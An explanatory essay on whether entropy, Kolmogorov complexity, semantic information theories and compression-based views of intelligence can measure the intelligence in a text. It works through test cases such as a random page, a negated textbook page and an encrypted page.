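# Shannon information and meaningful structure: can information theory measure how much intelligence a text or recording contains?

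## What entropy and Kolmogorov complexity count, and what they leave out

Information theory is the mathematical study of how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to store or send a message. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948. Its central quantity, entropy, is now used in telephone networks, file compression, statistics and the training of language models. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a second measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single string and requires no assumptions about the string's source. Both quantities are measured in bits and called "information".

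Calling entropy and Kolmogorov complexity measures of "information" is misleading if the word is taken in its everyday sense. A page of random letters has more entropy than a page of a physics textbook, and almost certainly a higher Kolmogorov complexity too. Yet more thought went into the textbook, and a student can learn more from it. Researchers have proposed several other quantities, most of them built from the same mathematics, to capture what these two measures miss. Whether any of them measures the intelligence in a text or recording is an open question.

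Part of the trouble is that "the intelligence in a text" can mean at least three things: the skill needed to write the text, what a reader (any person or machine that takes in a text or recording) can gain from it, or the skill needed to predict it character by character before seeing it. A text can easily rank high on one of these and low on another. A telephone directory takes little skill to write and is useful to anyone who wants a number, but no amount of skill will predict it. A proof may take years to find, even if a reader can learn from it in an afternoon.

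Six test objects make the differences easier to see:

- a random page: 1,000 characters, each an independent draw from the 26 letters and the space, with all 27 equally likely;
- a page of pi: the first 1,000 decimal digits of pi;
- a textbook page: 1,000 characters of sound introductory physics;
- a negated page: the textbook page with "it is false that" in front of every sentence;
- an encrypted page: the textbook page after encryption with a good modern cipher and a 128-bit key;
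- a chess record: the list of moves from a game between two grandmasters.

The encrypted page shows how widely the three meanings can differ for the same object. It contains all the skill that went into the textbook page, but a reader without the key gains nothing from it and would have to break the cipher to predict it.

### Surprisal, entropy and the engineering problem

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) addresses a practical problem. A telegraph company must build its line before it knows what messages the line will have to carry, so the design depends on the range of possible messages and how often each one occurs. Shannon acknowledged that messages usually have meaning, but wrote that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem."

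The basic quantity is surprisal, the information in one outcome. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log2(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and an event with one chance in 1,024 carries 10. The logarithm makes the surprisals of independent events add, so two fair coin tosses, which have four equally likely results, carry 2 bits.

Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each outcome counted in proportion to how often it occurs:

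H = Σ p(x) · log2(1/p(x))

One of Shannon's examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average weighted by probability, which is the entropy, is 1.75 bits per letter. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. Random text therefore has the highest entropy by definition. Shannon saw this as a strength of the measure, since equal odds leave the most uncertainty about what comes next.

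Shannon used entropy in a theorem about capacity. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a line carries C bits per second, a suitable code can send symbols at a rate as close as one likes to C/H per second, and no code can exceed that rate. An engineer who knows H can work out how much capacity the line needs. For this purpose, a random page is more demanding than a textbook page because it uses more of the line's capacity.

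Strictly speaking, entropy is a property of a source, so a single page has no entropy of its own. Suppose a machine can send only two messages, a physics textbook or a book of random letters, with equal odds. Its entropy is 1 bit, however long the books are, because a receiver who already has both books needs only one binary digit to know which one was sent. People who refer to "the entropy of a page" are treating the page as typical output of some larger source, such as written English.

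In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, the mathematician Weaver warned readers of Shannon's theory not to take "information" in its ordinary sense. A meaningful message and a nonsensical one can contain exactly the same amount of information. Weaver added a qualification that people tend to forget, which is that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning even if meaning is irrelevant to the engineering. Most later proposals start from that possibility.

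### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Anyone who can predict a source well can also compress its messages, and vice versa. To turn predictions into a code, one ranks the possible messages from most to least probable and gives each a codeword about log2(1/p) binary digits long, so common messages get short codewords and rare ones get long ones. In the four-letter example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average exactly 1.75 digits per letter, while a code that ignored the frequencies would need 2. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) states the general result that the shortest achievable average length lies between H and H + 1 bits per message. Entropy is therefore also the least average number of bits needed to encode a source, to within one bit, which becomes negligible for long messages.

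Any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity amounts to a forecast, whether or not its designer intended one. Each codeword of L bits can be read as a probability of 1/2^L for the message it encodes, and a theorem called the Kraft inequality guarantees that these probabilities never add up to more than 1.

Shannon made the argument more vivid in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. He wrote down a dash for each correct guess. After each miss, he told the person the right letter and wrote that down instead. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 89 correctly, so most of the record was dashes. An identical twin who always guessed the same way could still recover the whole passage from this record, because a dash would confirm a guess and a letter would correct it. Two copies of a computer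 program can play the twins, which is how a language model can compress files. The sender and the receiver run the same model, and the sender transmits only what the model fails to predict.

Real predictors have only estimates of the true probabilities. A predictor's cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, is the average surprisal it assigns to the text that actually comes. Lower loss means better prediction and a shorter encoding. Someone who wrongly believed that A, B, C and D were equally likely would have a loss of 2 bits per letter on Shannon's source, a quarter of a bit more than its entropy of 1.75. On average, no predictor can get its loss below the entropy of the source. Developers train language models by reducing this loss, and many people treat it as a measure of the models themselves.

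Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or 2 to the power of the loss when the loss is in bits. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing among. A loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, and the true 1.75 bits gives about 3.4.

Loss depends on the reader as well as on the text, so the same chess record can give different losses for different readers. Chess positions offer something like 30 legal moves on average, so a reader who knows only the rules faces about 4.9 bits per move, or roughly 400 bits for a game in which each side moves 40 times. The loss is much lower for a strong player, who will foresee many of the moves, and highest for a beginner who does not know the rules.

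### How many bits English carries

With 27 equally likely symbols, each character carries log2(27) = 4.755 bits, so the random page carries about 4,755 bits. English is far more predictable, and Shannon measured how much using its statistical patterns. Letter frequencies alone lower the figure to 4.03 bits per character. Accounting for the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and accounting for the previous two lowers it to about 3.1. A calculation from word frequencies gives 2.14.

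In 1948 Shannon had also generated text that had only these regularities. The version with equally likely letters begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". The version in which each word follows the previous one as often as it does in English looks like English but is nonsense. It contains the phrase "FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

Shannon had no frequency tables for sequences longer than a few letters, so he turned to the guessing game. When the guesser could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the numbers of guesses needed, Shannon derived a lower bound of 0.6 bits per character and an upper bound of 1.3. So 1,000 characters of English carry between 600 and 1,300 bits. The middle of that range is about 1,000 bits, roughly a fifth of the figure for the random page.

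Language models now do the guessing, and their results agree well with the old estimate. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 925 short stories from Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The loss is therefore about 3.7 bits per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character.

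*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports lower figures of 0.77 bits per character for human prose from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long-form prose by GPT-5, using Shannon's 27-symbol alphabet. Its method counts which characters follow each string, without using a language model, and leaves out strings that occur too rarely. This may lower the estimate, since only the more common strings remain.

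English may not have a fixed number of bits per character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave four language models longer and longer stretches of preceding text. At 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. In ordinary web text, the number of bits per character kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a floor, although Shannon had suspected that the curve would flatten out at around 100. About half of the fall came from a growing fraction of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. A late page in a long book may therefore take well under 1,000 bits to encode, and an isolated page may take more because its opening words have no text before them.

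Some evidence suggests that harder texts have a higher entropy rate. Shannon remarked that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally somewhat harder for his guessers to predict than ordinary literary prose. He also placed Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, at the high extreme of redundancy in English prose, since passages grow longer when translated into it, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* at the low extreme. Zhong and colleagues found the lowest entropy rates in children's stories, higher ones in fiction and the highest in modern poetry. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems required more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, but they caution that this may reflect the models' training data as much as the poems themselves.

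None of these groups tested textbooks, so where the textbook page falls on this scale is a guess. The scale would be a poor measure of difficulty in any case, because it rises from children's stories through fiction and poetry to the random page at the top.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov thought Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams better than a novel. Nobody has a probability distribution over possible novels, and it is doubtful that one exists. His alternative does not require a probability distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A million repetitions of "ab" have a very low K because a one-line program can print them. A string with no regularity has a K about equal to its own length because the shortest program that prints it has to contain the whole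 string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this with LISP and Java. Somebody can write, in LISP, a translator that turns Java programs into LISP programs. The shortest LISP program for x is then never longer than the shortest Java program for x plus the length added by including the translator, which is the same for every x. The same holds in the other direction. The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can matter a great deal for a single page. Somebody could design a language in which one short command prints the textbook page, and the page would then have almost no complexity in that language.

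A counting argument shows that nearly all strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but at most 2^m strings can have a program of m bits or fewer, because each program prints only one string. So at most 1 in 2^20 n-bit strings, which is less than one in a million, has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. The random page therefore almost certainly has a K close to 4,755 bits.

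The digits of pi look as disorderly as random digits, but a short program computes them. A million random decimal digits take about 3.3 million bits, while the first million digits of pi take a fixed program plus at most 30 bits or so to specify where to stop. The saving is smaller for a page of 1,000 digits, which would take only 3,322 bits as random digits, because the program uses up a fair part of that. Shannon had already noted that a machine that calculates pi involves no chance, so its entropy is zero and it needs no channel, because the person at the other end can build a second machine. He added that if this is impractical, an engineer may choose to ignore the knowledge and treat the digits as random, in which case each digit takes the full 3.32 bits.

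No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first one whose K exceeds a billion bits. But if this longer program is itself shorter than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. (If the program that computes K is enormous, the same argument works with a larger number than a billion.) In practice, a file compressor gives an upper bound on K, and a better compressor may give a lower one, but there is no general way to find out how far the bound is from K.

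Although entropy and K are defined differently, they are nearly equal on average when a simple process produces the messages. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that for any source whose probabilities a program can compute, the average K of its messages is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the source plus a constant. Moving to single strings therefore fixes the problem with novels but still ranks noise highest. K is a single total that doesn't separate what comes from a string's regularities from what is accidental.

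### The relabelling argument

The best-known complaint against entropy and Kolmogorov complexity is that both give noise a higher score than a textbook. A deeper complaint would remain even if someone found a way to subtract the noise.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages. Suppose a rule f turns each message into another and never turns two different messages into the same one. Then f(x) has exactly the probability that x had, so the list of probabilities is unchanged and H(f(X)) = H(X). Shannon proved a version of this for encoding machines with finite memory. If a second machine can undo what the first one does, the first machine's output has the same entropy per second as its input.

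For Kolmogorov complexity the rule has to be short. Take the shortest program for x, add a program for f, and the combination prints f(x). To get back, a program can try one candidate after another until it finds the string that f turns into f(x). Each trip costs at most the length of f plus a constant c that covers the joining code, so

|K(f(x)) − K(x)| ≤ K(f) + c

The negated page is an example. A very short program can put "it is false that" in front of every sentence, and deleting those words undoes the change. The textbook page and the negated page therefore have the same K to within a small constant, and a source of textbook pages has exactly the same entropy as a source of negated ones. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the text, so negating a whole library of sound physics would make every sentence false but change the library's complexity by at most the same small amount.

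Encryption is another such rule. With the key fixed, each page of text maps to a different encrypted page, so entropy stays the same. K changes by at most the 128 bits of the key plus the length of the cipher program. But a reader without the key and with realistic computing power can't tell the encrypted page from noise, and neither entropy nor K measures this change in what the reader can detect.

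The two pages differ in how their sentences relate to the world, which neither the probabilities nor the program lengths measure. The equal scores can still be defended as correct, because the information is in the negated page, and anyone who knows that the page came from the rule can undo the negation and learn all the physics. This defense is fair if the question is how much skill went into the page. It fails if the question is what a reader can gain, because a student who takes the negated page at face value ends up worse off than before.

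A language model trained on ordinary text would probably have a higher loss on the negated page, but this would be because claims that unsupported objects don't fall are rare in books, not because they are false. If all textbooks were negated, the same training would produce the opposite result.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran an experiment related to this idea. The training texts contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each problem type in another. Krestnikov then compared the probability that a trained model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training texts would give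 the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, put 59% on the correct solution when the alternative contained random errors. The smaller models showed no such preference. No model favoured the correct solution over one that followed the consistent false rule. The correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

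The parallel with the relabelling argument is suggestive but loose. Two further experiments designed to show that compression was the reason for the pattern failed to do so. In one exception to the pattern, a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The 86-million-parameter model put 55.6% on the right answer in that case, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that rule fared worse than the others.

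## Measuring a statement by the possibilities it rules out

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish the textbook page from its negation because they depend only on strings and their probabilities. Some philosophers start instead from what a sentence claims, and measure its information by the possibilities it rules out. D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, illustrates this with a weather forecast. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out every dry day. "It will rain and be windy tomorrow" also rules out the calm wet days, so it is more informative. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" rules out nothing. Karl Popper had compared scientific theories in much the same way in 1934, arguing that a law of nature is more informative the more it rules out.

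Carnap and Bar-Hillel turned this idea into a measure in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), and they published a similar journal article the following year. They had noticed that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, which leaves meaning out.

### Counting possible worlds

The theory begins with a finite list of objects and properties. A state description specifies which of the properties each object has, so it describes one complete way the world could be. Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate this with a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The census records six yes-or-no facts, so there are 64 possible state descriptions.

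Three yes-or-no facts, A, B and C, are enough to show how the measure works. They allow eight possible worlds. Each world gets a logical probability, which is a weight chosen before any evidence comes in, and the weights add up to 1. The simplest choice is 1/8 each. For any statement p, m(p) is the total weight of the worlds in which p is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two quantities from it:

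cont(p) = 1 − m(p)

inf(p) = log2(1/m(p))

"A and B" is true in two worlds, one where C is true and one where C is false. It rules out the other six, so m is 1/4, the content is 3/4 and the information is 2 bits.

| Statement | Worlds ruled out | Content (cont) | Information (inf), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| A | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A and B | 6 | 3/4 | 2 |
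| A and B and C | 7 | 7/8 | 3 |
| A and not A | 8 | 1 | infinite |

Inf has the same formula as surprisal, but it uses logical probability instead of how often a message occurs. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted both quantities because no single quantity satisfied all their intuitions. A has a content of 1/2, but B then adds only 1/4 and C only 1/8, even though the three facts are unrelated. Each fact adds 1 bit of inf.

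A drawback of this measure is that two statements can carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. In one of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's examples, an object has exactly one of 64 possible combinations of properties. One statement narrows these to 32, and another narrows them to a different 32 that share only one member with the first group. Each statement carries 1 bit, but together they leave only one combination and so carry 6 bits. Detective stories and many textbook explanations combine statements in this way, so adding up scores sentence by sentence could badly underrate a page.

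The results also depend on the weight given to each possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel pointed out that equal weights make it impossible to learn from experience, even though they look natural. Someone who uses them and has seen a hundred white swans still gives the next swan a probability of 1/2 of being white. With other weightings, each case raises the probability of similar ones. Under one of these, a single white swan raises the probability for the next from 1/2 to 2/3, and "the next swan is white" then carries 0.58 bits instead of 1. Many weightings allow this kind of learning, and logic alone isn't enough to choose between them.

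Carnap and Bar-Hillel also defined the information a statement adds to what someone already knows, and they used it to evaluate an imaginary intelligence test. In their example, Jones is bright, average or dull, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so learning which he is would provide 1.5 bits on average. A middling score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a high or low score rules out only one of the three possibilities. The test therefore provides only 0.25 bits on average, which they judged a poor result.

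The random page makes no statement, so the theory can't measure it directly. For such cases, Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested measuring the sentence that reports that the letters were sent. If all possible pages are equally likely, this sentence carries 4,755 bits, the same as Shannon's figure.

The textbook page and its negation carry equal information if they contain only simple yes-or-no facts, because asserting A, B and C leaves one possible world, and so does denying each of them. But a physics textbook contains general laws, and a law usually rules out far more than its denial. If a law holds in one of 1,024 equally likely worlds, it carries 10 bits. Its denial holds in the other 1,023 and carries about 0.0014 bits. Twenty independent laws like this would carry 200 bits, and their twenty denials less than 0.03 bits in total. These amounts don't depend on whether the laws are true, so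 a page of equally restrictive false laws would also carry 200 bits.

### Contradictions and proofs

The bottom row of the table has attracted the most criticism. A contradiction is true in no world, so it rules out everything and gets the highest possible score. For example, "a triangle has four sides" scores higher than the true statement that the Earth has only one moon. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, calling a contradiction "too informative to be true." Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, calls it the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox.

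A page of text counts as one statement joining all its sentences with "and", so a single misprint that contradicts another sentence would give the textbook page infinite information. The negated page can contradict itself even without a misprint. Suppose the textbook states that a ball is unsupported, and that if the ball is unsupported, it falls. In the logic Carnap and Bar-Hillel use, denying an "if" sentence means asserting its first half and denying its second. The negated page therefore claims both that the ball is supported and that it isn't, which raises its score from almost zero to infinity.

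Excluding contradictions, as some decision theorists do, removes only the end point of the scale. Wild claims would still score higher than cautious ones, so a false claim just short of a contradiction would get an enormous score.

Logical truths are true in every possible world, so they carry no information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel say that "17 × 19 = 323" has zero information, and that the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet at a point adds none to the axioms of geometry. A book of pure proofs therefore carries zero bits beyond its axioms. The page of pi also carries zero bits if we read it as a statement of pi's digits.

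They defend the theory by saying that it describes an ideal receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. They compare it to the theory of ideal gases, which is useful to physicists although no real gas is ideal. They also allow that a theorem may be highly informative to some people in another, psychological sense of information. The comparison with gases works for a weather report but much less well for a mathematics book, which is worth reading because its readers, unlike the ideal receiver, don't already know all of mathematics.

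### Floridi's truth requirement

Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), attributes the paradox to the assumption that information can be false. He argues that false information is not a kind of information, just as a false policeman is not a kind of policeman. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), he defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data.

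Floridi's measure starts from the actual situation and works out how far a statement is from it. Suppose A, B and C are all true. A false description gets an inaccuracy equal to the share of its parts that are wrong, which is 1/3 for "A and B and not C". A true but incomplete statement gets a vacuity equal to the share of possible worlds in which it holds, which is 2/8 for "A and B". The exact truth has a distance of 0, and logical truths and contradictions both have the maximum distance of 1. With θ for the distance,

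informativeness = 1 − θ²

The exact truth scores 1, the less specific truth "A and B" scores 0.94, and the false statement "A and B and not C" scores 0.89. The vague truth "A or B or C" holds in seven of the eight worlds and scores only 0.23. So a false statement can be more informative than a true one, even though Floridi denies that false statements are information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer for an event that 200 people will attend. The false statement "There will be 201 guests" is more useful to the caterer than the true statement "There will be between 100 and 200 guests".

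If the textbook page gives a complete and correct list of simple facts, it scores 1, and the negated page, which gets every part wrong, scores 0. A student would rank them the same way. But the scale has two serious limits. The scorer must already know the actual situation in full. Every complete and exact description also scores 1, whether it covers three facts or three million, so we can't use the scale to tell whether one book contains more than another.

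Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, found that the formula doesn't remove the paradox. Half of "A and not A" is wrong whatever the facts are, so counting errors gives it a distance of 1/2 and an informativeness of 3/4, but Floridi's conditions require a contradiction to score 0. A description with every part wrong does score 0, although the same conditions require it to score slightly more because it describes a possible world.

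Coghill proposes a replacement measure in which contradictions score 0 and a statement always scores the same as its denial. Coghill argues for this using the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A visitor who knows which is which can learn the safe door from either of them. Similarly, a student who knows that a statement has been negated can learn as much from it as from the original.

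Coghill's measure gives the negated page a different score from the original, because denying each sentence is different from denying the page as a whole. In a world with two facts, a page that states both correctly scores 1 and a page that denies each one scores 5/9. As the number of facts grows, the second score falls toward zero.

### Dretske and what a signal guarantees

Fred Dretske had already tied information to truth in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if that thing has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but not given that knowledge alone. If a fuel gauge reads "full" only when the tank is full, that reading carries the information that the tank is full. If the gauge sometimes sticks at "full", the reading doesn't carry that information, even when it happens to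 be right. Information in this sense is what can give someone knowledge, and it cannot be false.

Dretske required a probability of 1 because, with anything less, information would be lost as people pass it on. If each step in a chain were 99% reliable, a message would be about 37% reliable after 100 steps. But the requirement is strict. A textbook claim carries information only if the publisher would never have printed it if it were false, and few real textbooks meet that standard.

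Dretske's account handles the negated page well because it makes information depend on what the receiver knows. A reader who doesn't know about the negation gets none of the physics from the page, but for a reader who does, each sentence guarantees the original claim as well as the textbook did. Proofs remain a problem because a mathematical truth has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives.

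### Must information be true?

Any theory that makes truth part of the definition of information has trouble with the sentence "This is not semantic information." Lundgren shows that the sentence leads to a contradiction whether we assume it is true or false. If it is true, it counts as information, because it is also meaningful and well formed, but then what it claims is false. If it is false, it fails the truth condition and isn't information, but that is what it claims, so it is true.

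Thomas Macaulay Ferguson, who also constructed paradoxes of this kind, presented the choice as a dilemma. A theory that requires information to be true has to deal with sentences that both are and aren't information, while a theory without that requirement makes contradictions the most informative sentences. Coghill replies that dropping the truth requirement also has an odd result, because every statement would then carry both information and misinformation, unless "misinformation" means nothing.

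Lundgren avoids this problem by separating being information from being informative. A sentence can be information whether or not it is true, but how informative it is may depend on its truth. This fits how people talk about evidence. A jury that hears two conflicting witnesses has two pieces of information and must decide which is false. A weather forecast is information before anyone knows whether it is right.

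Lundgren's example of Newton's mechanics matters more for the textbook page than the self-referring sentence does. Introductory physics is largely Newtonian, and Newton's theory is strictly false, so requiring strict truth would disqualify much of the page. Floridi asks only that information be "truthful", as a map can be even though it shows a round Earth on flat paper. But how much an error matters depends on what the reader wants to do, so the same page would then be information for someone building a bridge but not for someone designing a satellite navigation system.

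### The scandal of deduction

None of these changes helps the book of proofs. D'Agostino explains why the trouble is general. Whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, every world that the conclusion rules out is one that the premises had already ruled out, so it adds nothing. Many philosophers of the early twentieth century welcomed this, because it explained why deduction can never lead from truth to falsehood. It also implies that centuries of work in mathematics have added no information to the axioms. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, called the failure to explain how deduction can be informative the "scandal of deduction". (Kolmogorov complexity has a similar blind spot, since a short program can list every theorem that follows from the axioms, though it may take a very long time to reach a particular one.)

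Hintikka's solution relies on the fact that people can't always tell when a description is of an impossible world. A town whose barber shaves exactly those residents who don't shave themselves sounds possible until somebody asks who shaves the barber. Hintikka worked with descriptions of limited depth, where depth is roughly the number of objects a description relates to each other at once. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that appear only when one extends them to more objects.

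Surface information gives such descriptions some probability, while depth information gives them none. A proof that exposes a hidden contradiction rules out one of these descriptions, so surface information rises and depth information stays the same. Depth information is what the ideal receiver would have, and no program can calculate it in general, because no program can decide which descriptions in this logic are consistent.

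By this measure, some proofs in a book add information and others add none. Surface information increases only when an argument has to consider more objects together than its premises do. Arguments that use only "and", "or", "not" and "if" never increase it, however hard they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, Floridi and D'Agostino (2009) examine the simple arguments that Hintikka's method counts as giving zero information. They find it odd to call such reasoning trivial when there is probably no efficient general method for checking it. They distinguish the information a reasoner actually has from "virtual information", which the reasoner assumes only temporarily to see what follows.

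The conclusion B follows from the premises "A or B" and "not A" without any further assumption. The conclusion C also follows from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", but no two of these premises can be combined directly. The reasoner has to suppose that A is true, which gives C, and then suppose that A is false, which gives B and therefore C again. This inference needs one layer of assumption, and harder ones need assumptions inside assumptions. Similarly, an easy sudoku can be solved by direct steps, while a hard one requires the solver to try a digit and see what follows.

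An inference is graded by how many layers of virtual information it needs. For any fixed number of layers, the time a computer needs to check an argument grows only as a power of the argument's length, though the power rises with each extra layer. With no limit on layers, the system covers all of ordinary propositional logic. In D'Agostino's account, only inferences that need no virtual information are uninformative, and real reasoners come closer to the ideal receiver as their computing power grows.

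This seems the most promising of the replies, because it values a proof by the work it saves the reader. It would give the derivations on the textbook page some credit, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure does not. But it measures difficulty rather than importance, so a pointless puzzle with five layers of assumption outranks a useful result with one. It also covers only propositional logic, while most mathematical proofs depend on claims about all numbers or all triangles.

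### Why nobody has scored a whole book

The languages in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's report are too simple for a physics textbook. They can express how many people in a town are old, but not measurable quantities such as length and mass. Carnap and Bar-Hillel expected their results to be of limited value for any language rich enough for science. Hintikka later extended the theory to a logic that can handle relations between objects, but his extension does not settle which weights to use.

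The number of possibilities also grows very fast. A hundred yes-or-no facts allow about 10^30 possible worlds. The number of different statements grows even faster, because any set of worlds corresponds to a statement. Coghill notes that 64 worlds allow 2^64 statements. Coghill's worked example stops at two facts because even three would mean 256 statements. For English as a whole, the number of possible worlds is infinite.

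Floridi's measure would also need a complete account of the truth to compare the book against, and Dretske's would require knowing how reliable each printed claim is and what each reader already knows. For all of them, somebody would have to translate the text into logic before any counting. For a sentence like "friction usually opposes motion", it is very unclear which worlds "usually" rules out.

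## The case that better compression is greater intelligence

Compressing a text does not require translating it into logic. A computer can compress a whole library without anyone defining words like "usually", and anyone can check the size of the resulting file. Some researchers think compression gets closer to intelligence than theories of meaning do, because understanding a text makes it easier to predict, and predictable text can be stored in fewer bits. A predictor that uses only spelling rules will save some bits, and one that also uses grammar will save more. One that uses information about physics can predict how a sentence about a dropped ball is likely to end, which saves further bits.

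The claim that better compression is greater intelligence is about predictors. When several predictors are tested on the same text, the one with the lowest loss has captured the most regularity in it. This doesn't imply that a text with higher loss contains more intelligence than one with lower loss, since a random page has the highest loss of all. People often confuse the two claims, but the evidence for the one about predictors is much better.

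### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, described a predictor that no computer program can beat by more than a fixed amount. It starts with every program that could print a text and gives each a weight of 1/2^L, where L is the program's length in bits. As the text comes in, it drops every program whose output doesn't match. The weights of the remaining programs determine the probabilities for the next character.

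Suppose the text begins 010101. A 20-bit program that prints "01" forever fits, and so does a 30-bit program that prints "01" three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^10 times the weight of the longer one, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. If these were the only two programs that fit, the odds that the next character is a 0 would be 1,024 to 1.

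The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the text comes from a source whose probabilities a program of k bits can compute. That program has a weight of about 1/2^k in the mixture, so the mixture gives any text at least 1/2^k of the probability that the true source gives it. Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about bits, correct to within a small constant:

bits used by Solomonoff's predictor ≤ bits used by someone who knows the true source + k

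The excess never grows beyond k, however long the text is. On the digits of pi, the predictor would use at most about as many extra bits as a short program for pi contains, then get practically every later digit right, while an ordinary file compressor would keep using 3.32 bits per digit. On the random page, the predictor would do no better than random guessing, because there is no pattern to find.

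No computer can run this predictor, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a year will print something tomorrow. The theory also ignores running time. Given a long enough encrypted book, the predictor would crack the cipher, since a program containing the key is far shorter than one listing the encrypted letters. Real predictors can therefore only partly approach the limit Solomonoff described, but his result gives "the best possible predictor" an exact meaning.

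### Compression as a test

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. An agent must predict the results of its actions to choose well, so Hutter combined the predictor with a planner that picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, compression is part of intelligence because the ideal agent needs an ideal compressor, but a compressor can't achieve goals without a planner.

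Since 2006 Hutter has also offered a prize for compressing Wikipedia without losing a single character. Matt Mahoney, who runs a similar contest called the Large Text Compression Benchmark, went further and argued that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. Mahoney's argument starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Suppose a predictor knows how probable every possible stretch of human conversation is. For any question, it can then calculate

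p(answer given the question) = p(the question followed by the answer) / p(the question)

and by drawing its answers with these probabilities it would talk just as people do. The argument is sound for a perfect predictor. It gives no guarantee for one whose loss is 1% too high, since that 1% might consist of exactly the mistakes that a judge would notice.

*tufazip* (He, 2026) presents Mahoney's view alongside two others. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows into new skills, while work inspired by Kenneth Stanley emphasises finding abstractions that make later problems easier. The paper concludes that compressing one file is a limited but concrete measure of intelligence.

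### The murder mystery

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration of this view in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues, in which the detective reveals the murderer's name on the last page. A reader has to solve the crime to predict that name well, so predicting the next word can require a great deal of thought.

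The example is convincing about that one word, but the word hardly affects the loss. A novel of 500,000 characters takes roughly 500,000 bits to encode. A reader who considers eight suspects equally likely needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, while one who has solved the crime and is 90% sure needs 0.15 bits. Solving the mystery therefore shortens the encoding by 2.85 bits, about one part in 175,000 of the total. A slightly better grasp of where the author puts commas could shorten it more.

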